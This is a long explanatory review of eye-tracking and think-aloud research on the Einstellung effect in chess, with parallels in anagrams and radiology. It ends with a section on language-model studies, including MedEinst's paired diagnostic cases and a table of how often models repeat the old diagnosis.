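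The researchers inferred the fourth step and do not report any measure of how a player's confidence changed during the search. The reasoning also has a gap, at least for this position. Looking at f7 and g8 again can correctly confirm that the smothered mate works, but it can't show whether a shorter mate exists. The player's mistake is to conclude from a failed search that there is no shorter mate, and a biased search could lead to that conclusion without making the smothered mate look any better.

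The bias "continues unconsciously", according to the abstract of the review. Bilalić and colleagues inferred this from the mismatch between where the cameras showed the players looking and what the players said they were doing. The inference is reasonable, because a player who doesn't know the shorter mate can hardly know that he is neglecting its squares. But the researchers do not report asking the players which squares they had looked at or whether the smothered mate kept coming back to mind. A player might have known that he kept returning to it and still have thought that he was giving other moves a fair chance.

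Bilalić and colleagues suggest that the same mechanism may cause many other biases. The abstract of the 2008 study mentions people who seek evidence for what they already believe and scientists who ignore results that don't fit their favoured theories. The review adds doctors who miss symptoms that conflict with a first impression, and an experiment in which people recalled fewer American states after researchers had named some as examples. In each case an idea already in mind interferes with something else, but this resemblance doesn't establish a common cause. People recalling state names, for instance, have nothing like a chessboard to look at. In 2010 Bilalić and colleagues left the question to future research and proposed tracking people's eyes while they solved Luchins's jug problems. In 2014 they wrote that research suggested many biases "are in fact variations" of the Einstellung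 effect, although the new eye-tracking evidence they described again came from chess.

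## A second eye-tracking study, with good moves, blunders and later recall

In the 2008 eye-tracking study, the players who missed the shorter mate saw a slightly different board from those who found it. In *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, Sheridan and Reingold (2013) compared players who made different choices on the same board. They also varied how good the familiar move was, and afterwards asked the players what they remembered thinking.

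The study's 34 players came from online chess forums and from clubs in Toronto and Mississauga. The 17 experts had Canadian ratings from 1876 to 2580, with an average of 2223. The 17 "novices" had no rating but were active club players, so they weren't beginners.

Each player saw 12 positions and had up to three minutes to choose White's best move in each. Eight were fillers that hid the purpose of the experiment. The other four seemed to offer a familiar checkmate in one corner of the board, but Black could prevent it. The smothered mate in the 2008 study worked, but here the familiar move began a mate that fails, so its value depended on what else White gained or lost by it.

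| Problem | Familiar move | Quality | Best move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Bishop to a7 | Good, but not best | Knight to g2 |
| 2 | Queen to g7 | Blunder | Knight to a3 |
| 3 | Queen to a7 or a8 | Blunder | Rook to g5 |
| 4 | Rook to g8 or knight to f7 | Blunder | Rook to b3 |

The fourth problem closely resembles the smothered mate. White sacrifices a rook on g8 instead of the queen, and a black bishop on h5 prevents the mate, as in the one-solution problem of 2008.

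For the analysis, Sheridan and Reingold drew a boundary around the corner that contained the familiar move, and the best move was always outside it. Five international masters and grandmasters who had not taken part rated the players' moves from 1 to 10, and two chess programs with ratings of about 3000 also scored them.

### A good move in the corner

In the first problem, White can give check by moving a bishop to a7. One expert later described how play might continue, with Black's knight taking the bishop, White's queen taking the knight, Black's king moving to c8 and White's queen moving to c5. White has then traded a bishop for a knight and has a more active queen, but there is no mate. The better moves take White's knight from e3 to g2 or c2.

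Eight of the 17 experts and eight of the 17 novices chose the bishop move. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 30 percentage points in either direction, so the equal numbers don't show that the two groups were equally susceptible. A novice who avoided the bishop move had not necessarily found a better one. Over the four problems, the experts' moves were clearly stronger.

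The other nine experts (53%) chose one of the two knight moves. This percentage falls between the success rates of masters and candidate masters in the second think-aloud experiment, which also asked for the best move. The average rating of these experts is close to the boundary between those two levels.

Sheridan and Reingold divided each attempt into four equal quarters and calculated the share of looking time players spent on the region in each quarter. That share did not reliably decline for the experts or the novices who chose the bishop move. The nine experts who chose a knight move looked at the region less and less, and their decline differed reliably from the pattern in both other groups.

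The nine successful experts accounted for the experts' gradual shift in gaze, while the eight who chose the bishop move looked at the board much as the novices did. Averaging over all 17 experts would have hidden this split and suggested that skill made the difference, because the experts as a group gradually looked away and the novices did not.

This comparison avoids two weaknesses of the 2008 study. Everyone looked at the same position, so differences between positions can't explain the difference in gaze. The familiar and better moves were also in separate parts of the board, whereas in the 2008 study several of the crucial squares played a role in both mates.

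The players' own choice of move determined which group they were in, so the nine successful experts may simply have been stronger than the other eight. The experts' ratings spanned about 700 points, and Sheridan and Reingold don't compare the two groups' ratings.

The order of events is also unclear. Ninomiya, Terai and Miwa (2022), in *Differences in the distribution of attention to trained procedure*, point out that dividing an attempt into quarters doesn't show when a player found the better move. The experts may have looked away from the corner because they had already found the knight move, as with the late rise in the one-solution group's curve in 2008. Someone who has settled on the bishop move also has good reason to keep checking a7.

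Finally, the result comes from one position and 25 players. The other three problems can't confirm it, because the familiar move in each was a blunder.

### Returning to the region

Total looking time can also mislead because it doesn't show how often a player looks away. Suppose two players each spend six of their last ten seconds looking at the corner. One stares at it without a break. The other looks at it four times, for a second and a half each time, and examines the rest of the board in between. Both spend 60% of the time on the corner, but only the first seems stuck.

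Counting dwells separates these two players, because for any one attempt:

share of looking time = number of dwells × average length of a dwell ÷ total looking time

The first player has one dwell of six seconds, and the second has four of 1.5 seconds each. Sheridan and Reingold found a smaller difference of this kind between experts and novices.

| Looking at the region, average over the four problems | Experts | Novices |
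|---|---|---|
| Share of looking time | 62% | 63% |
| Total time | 52.0 seconds | 51.4 seconds |
| Number of dwells | 27 | 18 |
| Average length of a dwell | 2.4 seconds | 3.4 seconds |

The two groups spent almost the same time looking at the region, but the dwells show that the experts left and came back about one and a half times as often.

In the first problem, the nine experts who chose a knight move spent less time looking at the corner than the players who chose the bishop move, but made more separate visits (dwells) to it. The gap in visits widened as the attempt went on.

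Sheridan and Reingold think these experts were working out how the better move would affect the pieces in the corner. One expert's explanation makes this plausible. The knight on e3 was the only piece not taking part in the attack, so the expert planned to bring it through c2 to b4 and then perhaps to a6, next to a7. The best move starts outside the corner region, but at least in this expert's plan it was meant to strengthen the attack there. A player who had found the move would therefore have good reason to look back at the corner.

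Other explanations are possible. A player who is still undecided between the bishop and the knight will also look back and forth between them. Strong players may need less time for each look, because they take in more of the board at a glance. The dwells are also reported as totals rather than rates, so a player who spends longer on a problem has more opportunity to return. Sheridan and Reingold don't report how long the successful experts spent on the first problem compared with the others. But a longer attempt wouldn't by itself explain why their returns became more frequent towards the end, since each attempt is divided into four equal quarters.

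In their article for chess players, Sheridan and Lahaye call the explanation speculation based on the experts' comments. The dwell count shows that these players looked away from the familiar move and returned to it, but not what they were thinking when they returned.

The same article describes one expert who spent much of the fourth problem looking at the corner with the false smothered mate, gradually began to look at the best move, and then chose it. An expert can evidently give a familiar idea a lot of attention and still find the better one.

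This matters for the 2008 result, because Bilalić and colleagues reported only shares of looking time. Their five players could have stared at the squares of the smothered mate or kept returning to them after trying other moves. They may have been comparing the smothered mate with other ideas that didn't work, though they weren't working out the effects of the shorter mate, which they never found. A count of dwells would have helped show whether they looked elsewhere between visits.

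### When the familiar move was a blunder

In the other three problems, the familiar move loses material or badly weakens White's position. No expert chose it, and most of the novices avoided it too. Both groups gradually looked away from the region.

In their 2014 article, Bilalić and colleagues write that all the experts and most of the novices "detected the alternative" in these problems. This overstates the result, since a player can avoid a blunder without finding the best move. Sheridan and Reingold claim only that the players avoided the familiar move.

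Their explanation is that a blunder provides feedback. Nobody told the players that the move was bad, but a player who works out the consequences and sees that White loses material knows the idea has failed, and may then be more motivated to look for something else. A move that improves White's position doesn't provide this feedback. Neither did the smothered mate in 2008, and Sheridan and Reingold suggest that it may have left players feeling that they had already solved the problem.

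On average, Sheridan and Reingold's players searched longer than the candidate masters in the first think-aloud experiment, who stopped after about eight seconds. If the experts' 52 seconds on the region made up 62% of their looking time, they spent roughly 84 seconds on each problem. But this average includes the three blunder problems, and players who thought the bishop move was good may have stopped much sooner.

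Something other than greater motivation could explain the blunder result. A player who rejects the familiar move has to look elsewhere for another, while a player who likes it can announce it straight away. Two equally motivated players could therefore look at the board differently. Sheridan and Reingold did not measure motivation, so their results can't separate these explanations.

Besides the quality of the familiar move, the problems differed in their arrangement of pieces and their best move, which may have been easier to find in some than in others. Every player saw the 12 problems in the same order, with the good bishop move third and the blunders seventh, ninth and last. By then the players had met one false checkmate, which may have made some of them more suspicious of the next.

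A cleaner test would use two versions of one position, with a single piece moved so that the familiar move is good in one and loses in the other. Bilalić and colleagues did something similar by moving a bishop, but their change determined whether the familiar mate worked.

### What the players remembered

After the last problem, Sheridan and Reingold showed the players the four test positions again, with the region outlined, and asked them to recall what they had been thinking about that region. Most said they had considered the familiar move first.

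The eye movements fit this account. Every attempt began with the player looking at the centre of the board. Experts first looked at the region after an average of 0.4 seconds, and novices after 0.7. The agreement between the two records makes it more likely that the player was already considering the familiar move. The quick look alone doesn't prove this, because the pieces around the black king might attract attention anyway.

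The recollections are most useful for the 16 players who chose the bishop move in the first problem. Two experts and four novices among them had not ruled out checkmate. One novice said, "By moving the bishop in, it is a checkmate." The other ten players thought the move would improve White's position, though several of the experts in this group weren't sure it was best. One described it as "unclear" but promising.

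A player who believes that a move gives checkmate has no reason to look for a better one, so it isn't puzzling that the player's eyes stay on that move. This may apply to as many as six of the 16. They were mistaken about the familiar move itself, whereas the smothered mate did work for the 2008 players, whose only mistake was thinking that nothing was quicker. The ten who saw that the bishop move was merely useful are closer to the 2008 players, although the doubtful experts were less confident than the players who had insisted that no shorter mate existed.

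The nine experts who chose a knight move said they had first ruled out a mate in the corner and then considered the better move. One said, "so I looked at the other side of the board". Their eyes had moved in the same order, first towards the corner, then gradually away from it.

These reports have limits. The players gave them after the whole session, when they had seen nine more positions since the first test problem. The question directed them to the region, so they were bound to talk about it. They also saw the position again and could reanalyse it. At least one expert seems to have done so, saying, "I was actually wrong to think that Ba7 leads to checkmate". This player remembered the original mistake but may have corrected it only during the interview. Sheridan and Reingold publish a selection of comments and compare them with the gaze of whole groups, so we can't check how well each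 player's account matched that player's own eye movements.

Even so, the players' accounts are consistent with their eye movements. Those who kept looking at the corner said they had found a promising move there, and those who looked away said they had rejected the mate and considered something else.

In 2008, by contrast, Bilalić and colleagues reported that players said they were looking for a better solution while their eyes stayed on the first one. Sheridan and Reingold found the same bias in gaze, but their experiment didn't reproduce this mismatch and wasn't designed to. They asked players for the best move "as quickly and as accurately as possible", so a player who liked the bishop move could announce it without claiming to have looked for a better one. They also recorded no think-aloud reports to compare with the eye movements made at the same time.

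Bilalić and colleagues therefore have good reason to write that the newer study corroborates their eye-tracking work, but only on where players looked. The evidence for the mismatch between where players looked and what they reported still comes from five players and one position.

### Later studies

No later study appears to have directly repeated either of these chess experiments. Reingold and Sheridan published further eye-tracking work on chess in 2023, but it was about how players detect a double check.

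The closest follow-ups concern other tasks. In a conference talk in September 2022, Mario Graf presented six eye-tracking experiments with a similar pattern, in which only the people who solved the problem managed to turn away from the elements that no longer mattered. The abstract doesn't name the task, but it describes people learning a method by solving a series of similar problems, which sounds more like Luchins's water-jug problems than chess. Ellis and Reingold (2014), in *The Einstellung effect in anagram problem solving*, tracked people's eyes as they rearranged letters into a five-letter word. People did worse when three of the letters already spelled a familiar word than when the same three letters were scrambled.

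Ninomiya and colleagues designed their own experiment to address the problem of timing. They taught Japanese undergraduates to reach a target number by subtracting two jugs from a third, then gave them 50 problems that a single subtraction would also solve. The screen showed the jugs for the long method on the right, the extra jug for the short method on the left, and the shared jug in the middle. Since each problem had its own answer, the researchers could examine where people looked during the problems just before the one where they first reported the short method.

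Early in the training, the 21 people who later found the short method and the 15 who never did spent similar shares of their looking time on the left side, 14% and 16%. On the last problem before their discovery, those who found the method spent 12% of their looking time there, compared with an estimated 3% for the others at the same stage. So in this task the difference in gaze appeared before people reported the better method, and it developed because those who never found it increasingly ignored the left side. This makes it more plausible that the successful chess experts' eyes also began to wander before they found the knight move, but the task was arithmetic, and people were again grouped by whether they succeeded.

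Pope-Caldwell and Washburn (2022), in *Overcoming cognitive set bias requires more than seeing an alternative strategy*, reported a result that looks quite different from those of the chess studies. They taught 67 American undergraduates to click on two squares in the right order and then on a triangle. In half of the later trials, the triangle was visible from the start, and clicking on it immediately was also correct. Sixty of the 67 still used the full sequence on most of these trials. Yet before doing so, they were more likely to look at the triangle's location when the triangle was visible than when the location was empty.

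Pope-Caldwell and Washburn conclude that people in this task saw the shortcut but were reluctant to try it. They suggest that the chess results differ because the better move was no more visually prominent than the familiar one, whereas the triangle was the most noticeable thing on the screen. The triangle was also the last step of the method people already knew, which gave them another reason to look at it. When the researchers showed 34 of the students a video of someone using the shortcut, 24 adopted it on most trials, but the other ten hardly used it.

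## What gaze can and cannot show about thinking

The candidate masters in the 2008 study said they were looking for a shorter mate while their eyes favoured the squares of the smothered mate. To infer their thoughts from this, we have to assume that people think about what they look at. They often do, but they can also think about things they aren't looking at, or look straight at something without noticing it.

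### The eye-mind assumption

In 1980 the psychologists Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter built a theory of reading on two assumptions. *Regression analyses as a tool for studying reading processes* (Kliegl, Olson and Davidson, 1982) describes and criticises both. The immediacy assumption is that readers do all the work they can on a word while they are looking at it. In "The old train the young", for example, they choose a meaning for "train" before they reach the words that show it is a verb. The eye-mind assumption is that readers process only the word they are looking at. If both are right, readers look at a word for as long as they need to process it. Just and Carpenter's model accounted for 72% of the variation between words in the average time 14 readers spent looking at them.

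Two of Kliegl and colleagues' objections also matter for chess. The first is that readers often skip short words. Under the theory, a skipped word has a processing time of zero, yet readers skip "the" more often than they skip three-letter verbs, so they must take in something about a word before they look at it.

The second objection is that averaging across readers can strengthen a pattern that has nothing to do with thought. Kliegl ran a computer simulation that scattered fixations over a text partly at random, with no understanding involved. Longer words still received more looking time, because they take up more space. The correlation between word length and looking time was 0.47 when he averaged two simulated readers and 0.77 when he averaged eight.

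*Incorporation of prior knowledge and habits while solving anagrams* reports that scanning habits, such as moving between neighbouring letters or starting at the top, also strongly influence where people look for a solution.

These problems are another reason to compare the two 2008 groups with each other, since they saw almost the same board. But the bishop that Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet moved to h5 is next to both g5 and h6, and may have drawn some looks to those squares.

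Theories of eye movements in reading may not apply to chess. *Using E-Z Reader to Simulate Eye Movements* notes that researchers had made very little effort to find out whether the assumptions of such models hold for other tasks. Even in reading, gaze can fail to reflect thought. During mindless reading, the subject of Schad's dissertation, the eyes keep moving across the text while the reader's mind is elsewhere.

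There is direct evidence that gaze follows thought in chess. Sheridan and Reingold (2014), in *Expert vs. novice differences in the detection of relevant information*, made two versions of each of eight problems by changing one bishop into a knight. This put the best move in a different part of the board, so the region that mattered in one version was irrelevant in the other. When they found the best move, both experts and novices had spent more time looking at the region that mattered.

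Experts made an average of 2.19 fixations on their first visit to the relevant region, compared with 1.39 on their first visit to the irrelevant one. Novices made about two in either. The analysis excludes attempts that ended in a weaker move. It supports the conclusion that players who keep looking at one side of the board are thinking about that side. Because the regions were large, it can't show that a player looking at g8 isn't thinking about h7, the diagonally adjacent square.

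### What players see without looking at it

*Visual Span in Expert Chess Players* (Reingold, Charness and colleagues, 2001) measured how much of a board players use at a single glance. Two versions of a position alternated on a screen, and the player had to find the one piece that changed. The pieces were visible only in a circle around where the player was looking, and grey blobs hid the rest. The researchers adjusted the circle's size until the player found the change as fast as with the whole board in view.

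Experts needed a much larger circle than intermediate players or novices, but only for positions from real games. When the researchers shuffled the pieces, all three groups needed circles of about the same size. So the experts' advantage came from using familiar arrangements of pieces some distance from where they were looking, not from better eyesight in general.

Reingold and colleagues gave another 40 players a simpler task on a three-by-three board. The players started with their eyes on the empty central square and had to decide whether the king was in check. Experts answered without moving their eyes in 15.9% of trials, compared with 2.6% for intermediate players and 1.6% for novices. Experts also made the fewest errors. The experts' average rating was 2117, about the same as that of the candidate masters in the first think-aloud experiment, so this ability is not confined to grandmasters.

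When experts did move their eyes, they often looked between the pieces. In *It Takes Two*, Bilalić, Kiesel and colleagues (2011) also found that, on a similarly small board, experts identified pieces and checks while looking beside the pieces or at the centre, whereas novices tended to look directly at the pieces.

*A Role of Peripheral Vision in Chess?* (de Winter, Koelmans and colleagues, 2023) tested players on a full board, where there is more to take in. Fifteen players memorised positions for 20 seconds each and then rebuilt them. Again, everything outside a circle that followed the player's gaze was grey. The table gives the average share of pieces that players put on the right square.

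| Width of the visible circle | Experts | Intermediate players | Novices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 squares | 39% | 30% | 21% |
| 3.7 squares | 74% | 42% | 34% |
| 5.5 squares | 81% | 48% | 38% |
| 7.3 squares | 81% | 51% | 37% |
| Whole board | 81% | 56% | 34% |

Experts lost about half their accuracy when they could see little more than the square they were looking at, but they were nearly as accurate with a visible circle 3.7 squares wide as with the whole board. Each group had only five players. They could move the circle around for 20 seconds, so the figures don't measure what a player sees in one glance. The researchers warn that experts may have guessed some pieces from their knowledge of chess.

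Still, a circle of that width, centred on one square, includes most of the eight squares around it. In the smothered-mate position, g7 and h7 both touch g8, and h6 touches g5, so three of the four crucial squares for the shorter mate are next to a crucial square for the familiar one. A candidate master looking at g8 could probably see the pawns on g7 and h7. Only the bishop on b2 was far away, and a strong player would hardly forget it was there.

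This makes it unlikely that the players missed the shorter mate because they couldn't see the pieces involved. They didn't think of putting the queen on h6, an empty square.

Noticing pieces in peripheral vision can also hinder a player. *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) describes an earlier experiment in which players had to say whether a marked piece was giving check while ignoring a second piece. Experts were slower when the marked piece was not giving check but the other one was, evidently because they had noticed the check they were supposed to ignore. Reingold and Sheridan compare this to the Einstellung effect, in which players also have trouble ignoring something familiar. If the comparison is right, the smothered mate could keep distracting a player who had looked away from it.

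### Positions that exist only in the player's head

Chess players spend much of their time thinking about positions that are not on the board. In the 2008 problem, the two mating sequences diverge only after the first check. By then the queen is on e6, the king is in the corner and g8 is empty, but the screen still showed the queen on e2 and the king on g8.

An eye tracker records the square a player looks at, but not how many moves ahead the player is thinking. A player looking at g8 might be noticing the king, imagining the queen sacrifice three moves later, or checking whether the king could return there after the queen goes to h6.

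A player may also work out moves with little help from the eyes, as blindfold players do. De Winter and colleagues point out that looking away from the board sometimes helps with long calculations. Similarly, people solving other kinds of problems tend to blink more and make fewer fixations before a solution comes to them suddenly.

*Expertise-dependent visuocognitive performance of chess players in mating tasks* (Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues, 2024) used eye-tracking glasses to record where 58 players looked as they searched for mates in one to six moves on a real board. Because it was a study of gaze, the paper noted that none of the players had experience of blindfold chess. Experts directed 60% of their fixations to empty squares in the easy problems, 72% in the medium ones and 49% in the difficult ones, compared with 51%, 58% and 50% for novices.

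A look at an empty square is hard to interpret because the player might be trying to see the pieces on either side of it or imagining a piece moving there. Either explanation could also apply to a novice, and the groups hardly differed on the difficult problems.

Küchelmann and colleagues also counted fixations on the king, the attacking pieces and the squares those pieces would move to. Experts solved more problems than the other groups, but only 16% to 23% of their fixations fell on these squares. Evidently, a player can look for a mate, and often find it, with most fixations elsewhere. A low share of fixations on the shorter mate's squares in the 2008 study is therefore weak evidence that players weren't looking for it, unless we compare that share with the share among players who found the mate.

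The two groups' eye movements did differ. Players in the one-solution group had to imagine the same queen move after the same first check, and their eyes concentrated on the shorter mate's squares before they announced it, so imagining the position did not keep their eyes away from it. If the two-solution players had worked through the same line, we would expect at least some of the same concentration.

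### Anagrams and lung scans

The anagram experiment by Ellis and Reingold also tested whether a familiar but unhelpful pattern would hold people's gaze. Sixty students each saw 72 anagrams, with three letters together in the centre of the screen and three separate letters around them. In half the problems, the central letters formed a word. The solution always used all three central letters and two of the outer ones, leaving one outer letter unused.

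Students took an average of 15.3 seconds to solve an anagram when the central letters formed a word and 13.4 seconds when they were scrambled. Although the word slowed them down, individual looks at the centre were shorter when it contained a word, and looks at the surrounding letters were longer. Ellis and Reingold suggest that a word is easy to keep in mind, so solvers can look elsewhere, but that fitting new letters into it is harder.

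The Einstellung effect appeared here without the bias in gaze, which matters for explaining the chess effect. In Sheridan and Reingold's 2013 chess experiment, however, players who chose the good but inferior bishop move kept looking at it. The difference may be that a three-letter word can be remembered at a glance, while a chess attack involves several pieces and future moves. Either way, looking away from a familiar idea doesn't prove that someone has stopped thinking about it.

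People's eye movements also changed before they reported an answer in a study of anagrams. In *Eye movements reveal solution knowledge prior to insight*, Ellis, Glaholt and Reingold (2011) arranged five letters in a circle. Four formed a word, and the fifth, a consonant, was not needed. At first people looked at the extra consonant as much as at the other consonants, but several seconds before they responded, they gradually began to look at it less. This happened whether or not they said the answer had come to them in a flash.

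The later experiment with central words found the same pattern and shows more clearly what the students reported. After each problem, they chose a description of how they had solved it, such as that the solution came suddenly out of nowhere or that they built it up step by step. They described 69% of their correct solutions as sudden. Yet in the second half of these attempts, they looked less at the useless letter than at the useful ones, as they did when they solved the anagram in other ways. When they failed to solve it, they looked slightly more at the useless letter.

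Ellis and colleagues may be right that people had partial knowledge of the solution before they were aware of it, but the reports don't establish this. One of the descriptions that counted as sudden was that the person had tried various arrangements and then the answer had come. Someone could consciously decide that a letter didn't fit, go on trying arrangements with the others, and truthfully choose that description. The students classified how the whole solution arrived and had no opportunity to mention a letter they had ruled out.

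The gradual change in the average may also hide abrupt changes in individuals. If one person stops looking at the letter four seconds before answering and another stops two seconds before, their average will decline over two seconds even though each person's gaze changed abruptly.

In insight problems, by contrast, people's reports were related to where they had looked. *The temporal dynamics of insight problem solving* (Bilalic et al., 2019) found that people often paid increasing attention to the crucial elements before they solved the problem. The earlier this increase began, the less sudden the solution felt. So a feeling of suddenness sometimes provides information about the process, though it can't replace a record of it.

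Directing the eyes can also affect whether people succeed. *Eye Movements and Problem Solving* describes two experiments with a puzzle about destroying a tumour with lasers without harming the healthy tissue around it. In the first, people who solved the puzzle looked at one part of the diagram more than those who didn't. In the second, the researchers highlighted that part, and more people solved the puzzle. Nobody appears to have tried highlighting h6 in the smothered mate problem.

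People can look directly at something without noticing it. Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe published the best-known demonstration in 2013. They asked 24 radiologists to search five sets of lung scans for small white nodules that can be a sign of cancer. In the last set, they inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the radiologists didn't notice it, and eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it. In Hughes's article *When Experts Go Blind* (2013), Drew calls this "a vivid example that looking at something and seeing it are different".

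Unlike the radiologists, who were not looking for gorillas, the chess players wanted the kind of mate they missed. *Inattentional blindness in medicine*, a review of research on doctors who overlook things in plain view, describes a closer parallel. Radiologists who find one abnormality in an image can become less likely to notice others. Like the chess players, they already have a correct finding when they miss the next one. The review also warns that such failures don't all have the same cause. A radiologist might stop looking too soon, or look at the second abnormality without recognising it, and the missed diagnosis alone doesn't show which happened.

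### Reporting a goal and describing a search

Gaze is an imperfect record of thought, but speech can also provide evidence. In an influential 1980 article, *Verbal Reports as Data*, and a later book, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued that people can report what is in their attention at the moment. Someone doing mental arithmetic can say "carry the two" because those words are already part of the thinking, while someone imagining a shape must first put it into words, which may slow them down but doesn't necessarily change their thinking.

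Reports become less reliable when people have to explain or summarise what they are doing. People asked "How did you decide?" may never have attended to the causes of their decision, so they may answer with a plausible theory of their own behaviour. Delay also makes reports less reliable, because people forget steps and fill in the gaps.

Even a good report leaves things out. Players who recognise the smothered mate can say "there's a smothered mate here", but they can't describe how their memory retrieved it, however honest they are, because only the result comes to mind. In Ericsson and Simon's view, such gaps make a report incomplete but don't make the rest of it false.

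A player who says "I am looking for a shorter mate" is reporting a goal. The players had just been told to find the shortest win, so they would have had that goal in mind and could report it accurately. A player who said "Queen to h6, but the pawn takes" would be reporting a step in the search, which a researcher could compare with the position and with where the player was looking.

The opening specialists in the third think-aloud experiment gave more specific reports when they named the right plan and rejected it. In the published accounts of the smothered-mate problem, players report only that they looked for something shorter, though they may have said more on the tapes. This general statement about a goal can differ from the record of which squares they looked at without contradicting it.

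### Four readings of the mismatch

At least four accounts of what the players were doing fit the basic result. They make different predictions about where players would look, what they would say if they reported every move they considered, and what would happen if they had to keep searching for another minute.

| Reading | Moves the player would name | Where the player would look | Effect of another minute |
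|---|---|---|---|
| No search took place | None, or the smothered mate again | At the smothered mate, or nowhere in particular | None, unless the player began to search |
| The player searched only among similar ideas | Variations on the smothered mate | Mostly at its squares and those nearby | More variations, but few new solutions |
| A real search ended early | A few different ideas | At several parts of the board, briefly | Many players would find the shorter mate |
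| The search went on without eye movements | Moves to squares the player hardly looked at | Anywhere | Players might find the mate without looking at its squares |

The one-solution problem shows that the players were able to find the shorter mate, but it does not weaken the first reading, because a player who never searched the first time would have produced the same results.

The search times suggest that players who missed the shorter mate were still searching. In the think-aloud study, they took about as long after noticing the smothered mate as the players who found the shorter one. The successful players must have been searching in those few seconds, since they found a new solution. The others could have been doing nothing, but it is simpler to suppose that they were searching too and thought of worse moves. In Küchelmann and colleagues' summary of Adriaan de Groot's early think-aloud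 research, grandmasters and weaker players considered similar numbers of moves, but the grandmasters identified good ones faster.

Candidate masters gave up after a median of eight seconds, which allows very little searching. Reingold and colleagues cite an estimate that grandmasters generate perhaps 100 positions in a few minutes. If "a few minutes" means three, that is four or five positions in eight seconds. The shorter mate takes five single moves from the first check to checkmate, counting Black's replies. A player could barely get through that line in eight seconds, although recognising part of it would help.

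The third reading has a lot in its favour, and some candidate masters would probably have found the shorter mate if they had kept going. But stopping early doesn't explain why players favoured the smothered mate's squares while they were still searching. If they had been trying a fair sample of moves and had run out of patience, their gaze should have looked more like that of the one-solution group before that group found the answer.

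The second reading explains the bias better. A player who tried to shorten the smothered mate by a move, by changing the order of the checks or bringing the queen in sooner, would really be searching but would keep looking at the same squares. In the water-jug experiment by Blech and colleagues, the people who kept varying the practised method were searching in much the same way.

Against this reading, the players also spent much of their time looking at squares outside both sets, some of which may have belonged to quite different ideas. The dwell counts from 2013 also show that a player can leave a familiar idea and return to it repeatedly. The evidence fits a search that mostly focused on the smothered mate better than one that never left it.

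A search without any eye movements is harder to rule out. Suppose one of the five players imagined the queen on h6 for half a second, thought the pawn could take it, and dismissed the move. Looking at h6 for that half-second would add 10 percentage points to that player's share for a five-second period but only two points to the group average, and imagining the move without looking there would add nothing. The published curves couldn't reveal the moment in either case.

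It is much less likely that the players carried out a long and wide search in their imagination. They were able to find the shorter mate, so such a search would probably have found it, and the one-solution group's eyes moved to the relevant squares when they worked out the mate. The fourth reading remains possible only for brief thoughts that did not show in the players' gaze.

The most plausible account combines the second and third readings: the players searched mainly among ideas suggested by the smothered mate, and stopped before they had tried much else. The narrow search and the early stopping may have reinforced each other, because a player who keeps producing variations that don't work has some reason to think there is nothing more to find. How much each contributed is unknown, but making players search for a full two minutes while naming every move would help considerably in separating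 their effects.

### A true report that misleads

On this account, the players were telling the truth, which fits their shock when they saw the answer. They wanted a shorter mate, spent time trying to find one, and would have announced it if they had succeeded.

When a strong player says that he has looked for a shorter win, his report can mislead us because we assume he considered the promising moves, including any that win in three. The player seems to have made the same assumption about himself. He concluded that there was no shorter win because he had found none, but that conclusion is only as reliable as his search.

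A small calculation shows how much depends on this. Suppose a player starts out thinking that a shorter mate is as likely as not, and let *d* be the chance that his search would find one if it existed. After he has searched and found nothing, the chance that a shorter mate exists is:

(1 − *d*) ÷ (2 − *d*)

The expert judges in the think-aloud study predicted that 59% of candidate masters would find the shorter mate. If *d*, the chance of finding a shorter mate when one exists, is 0.59, an unsuccessful search lowers the chance that one exists from 50% to 29%. But none of the 16 candidate masters in the two studies found it. If *d* was close to zero, the chance stays close to 50%, so an unsuccessful search is almost no evidence that there is no shorter mate.

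He can't easily notice this, because he remembers searching. If he said "I tried the queen on h6, but the pawn takes it," he would be mistaken, but another player could correct him by pointing to the bishop on b2.

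## Language models: experiments that change the problem or the written reasoning

Bilalić and colleagues moved one bishop and checked whether players' answers changed. Researchers can run the same kind of experiment on language models with fewer complications. A chess player who has just failed the two-solution problem brings that experience to the one-solution problem, whereas a model can answer each version in a separate session with no memory of the other. Researchers can also rewrite a reasoning trace halfway through and let the model continue from the altered text, which they can't do with a chess player's thoughts.

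### Changing the problem

Researchers have tested language models for the Einstellung effect since at least 2023. *Large Language Models are Fixated by Red Herrings* (2023) used puzzles from the British quiz show *Only Connect*, in which contestants group clues despite misleading connections. *Is your LLM trapped in a Mental Set?* (2025) gave mathematical problems to Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o and treated their many-step solutions as a sign of mental set. This is weak evidence, because models often need to write out steps to answer correctly. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) came closer to the chess design by slightly altering famous problems, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Qwen3-32B and OpenAI's o3 reverted to the familiar solution even though it no longer worked.

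*MedEinst* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) applied this idea to medical diagnosis with 5,383 pairs of cases covering 49 diseases. The control case and trap case in each pair differ only in the details that decide between two diseases. In one pair, a 22-year-old man has sudden, knife-like chest pain, difficulty breathing, a fast heartbeat, low blood oxygen and a relative who has had a collapsed lung. In the control case, he has previously had a collapsed lung himself, and the correct diagnosis is a collapsed lung. In the trap case, he has instead had a blood clot in a deep vein, which points to a clot in the lungs. The baseline model diagnosed a collapsed lung in both cases.

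The main measure counts only pairs in which the model got the control case right:

bias trap rate = pairs in which the model repeats the control diagnosis in the trap case ÷ pairs in which it diagnosed the control case correctly

Out of every 1,000 pairs, GPT-5 diagnosed about 543 control cases correctly. In the matching trap cases, it repeated the old diagnosis 282 times (a bias trap rate of 52%), gave the correct new diagnosis 158 times, and gave a third diagnosis 103 times. The last three columns of the table give this breakdown for several models.

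| Model | Control case correct | Trap case: old diagnosis | Trap case: correct | Trap case: another diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 52% | 29% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 54% | 61% | 20% | 19% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42% | 43% | 29% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 42% | 46% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 43% | 29% | 27% |
| Baichuan-M2-32B (medical) | 45% | 66% | 16% | 18% |

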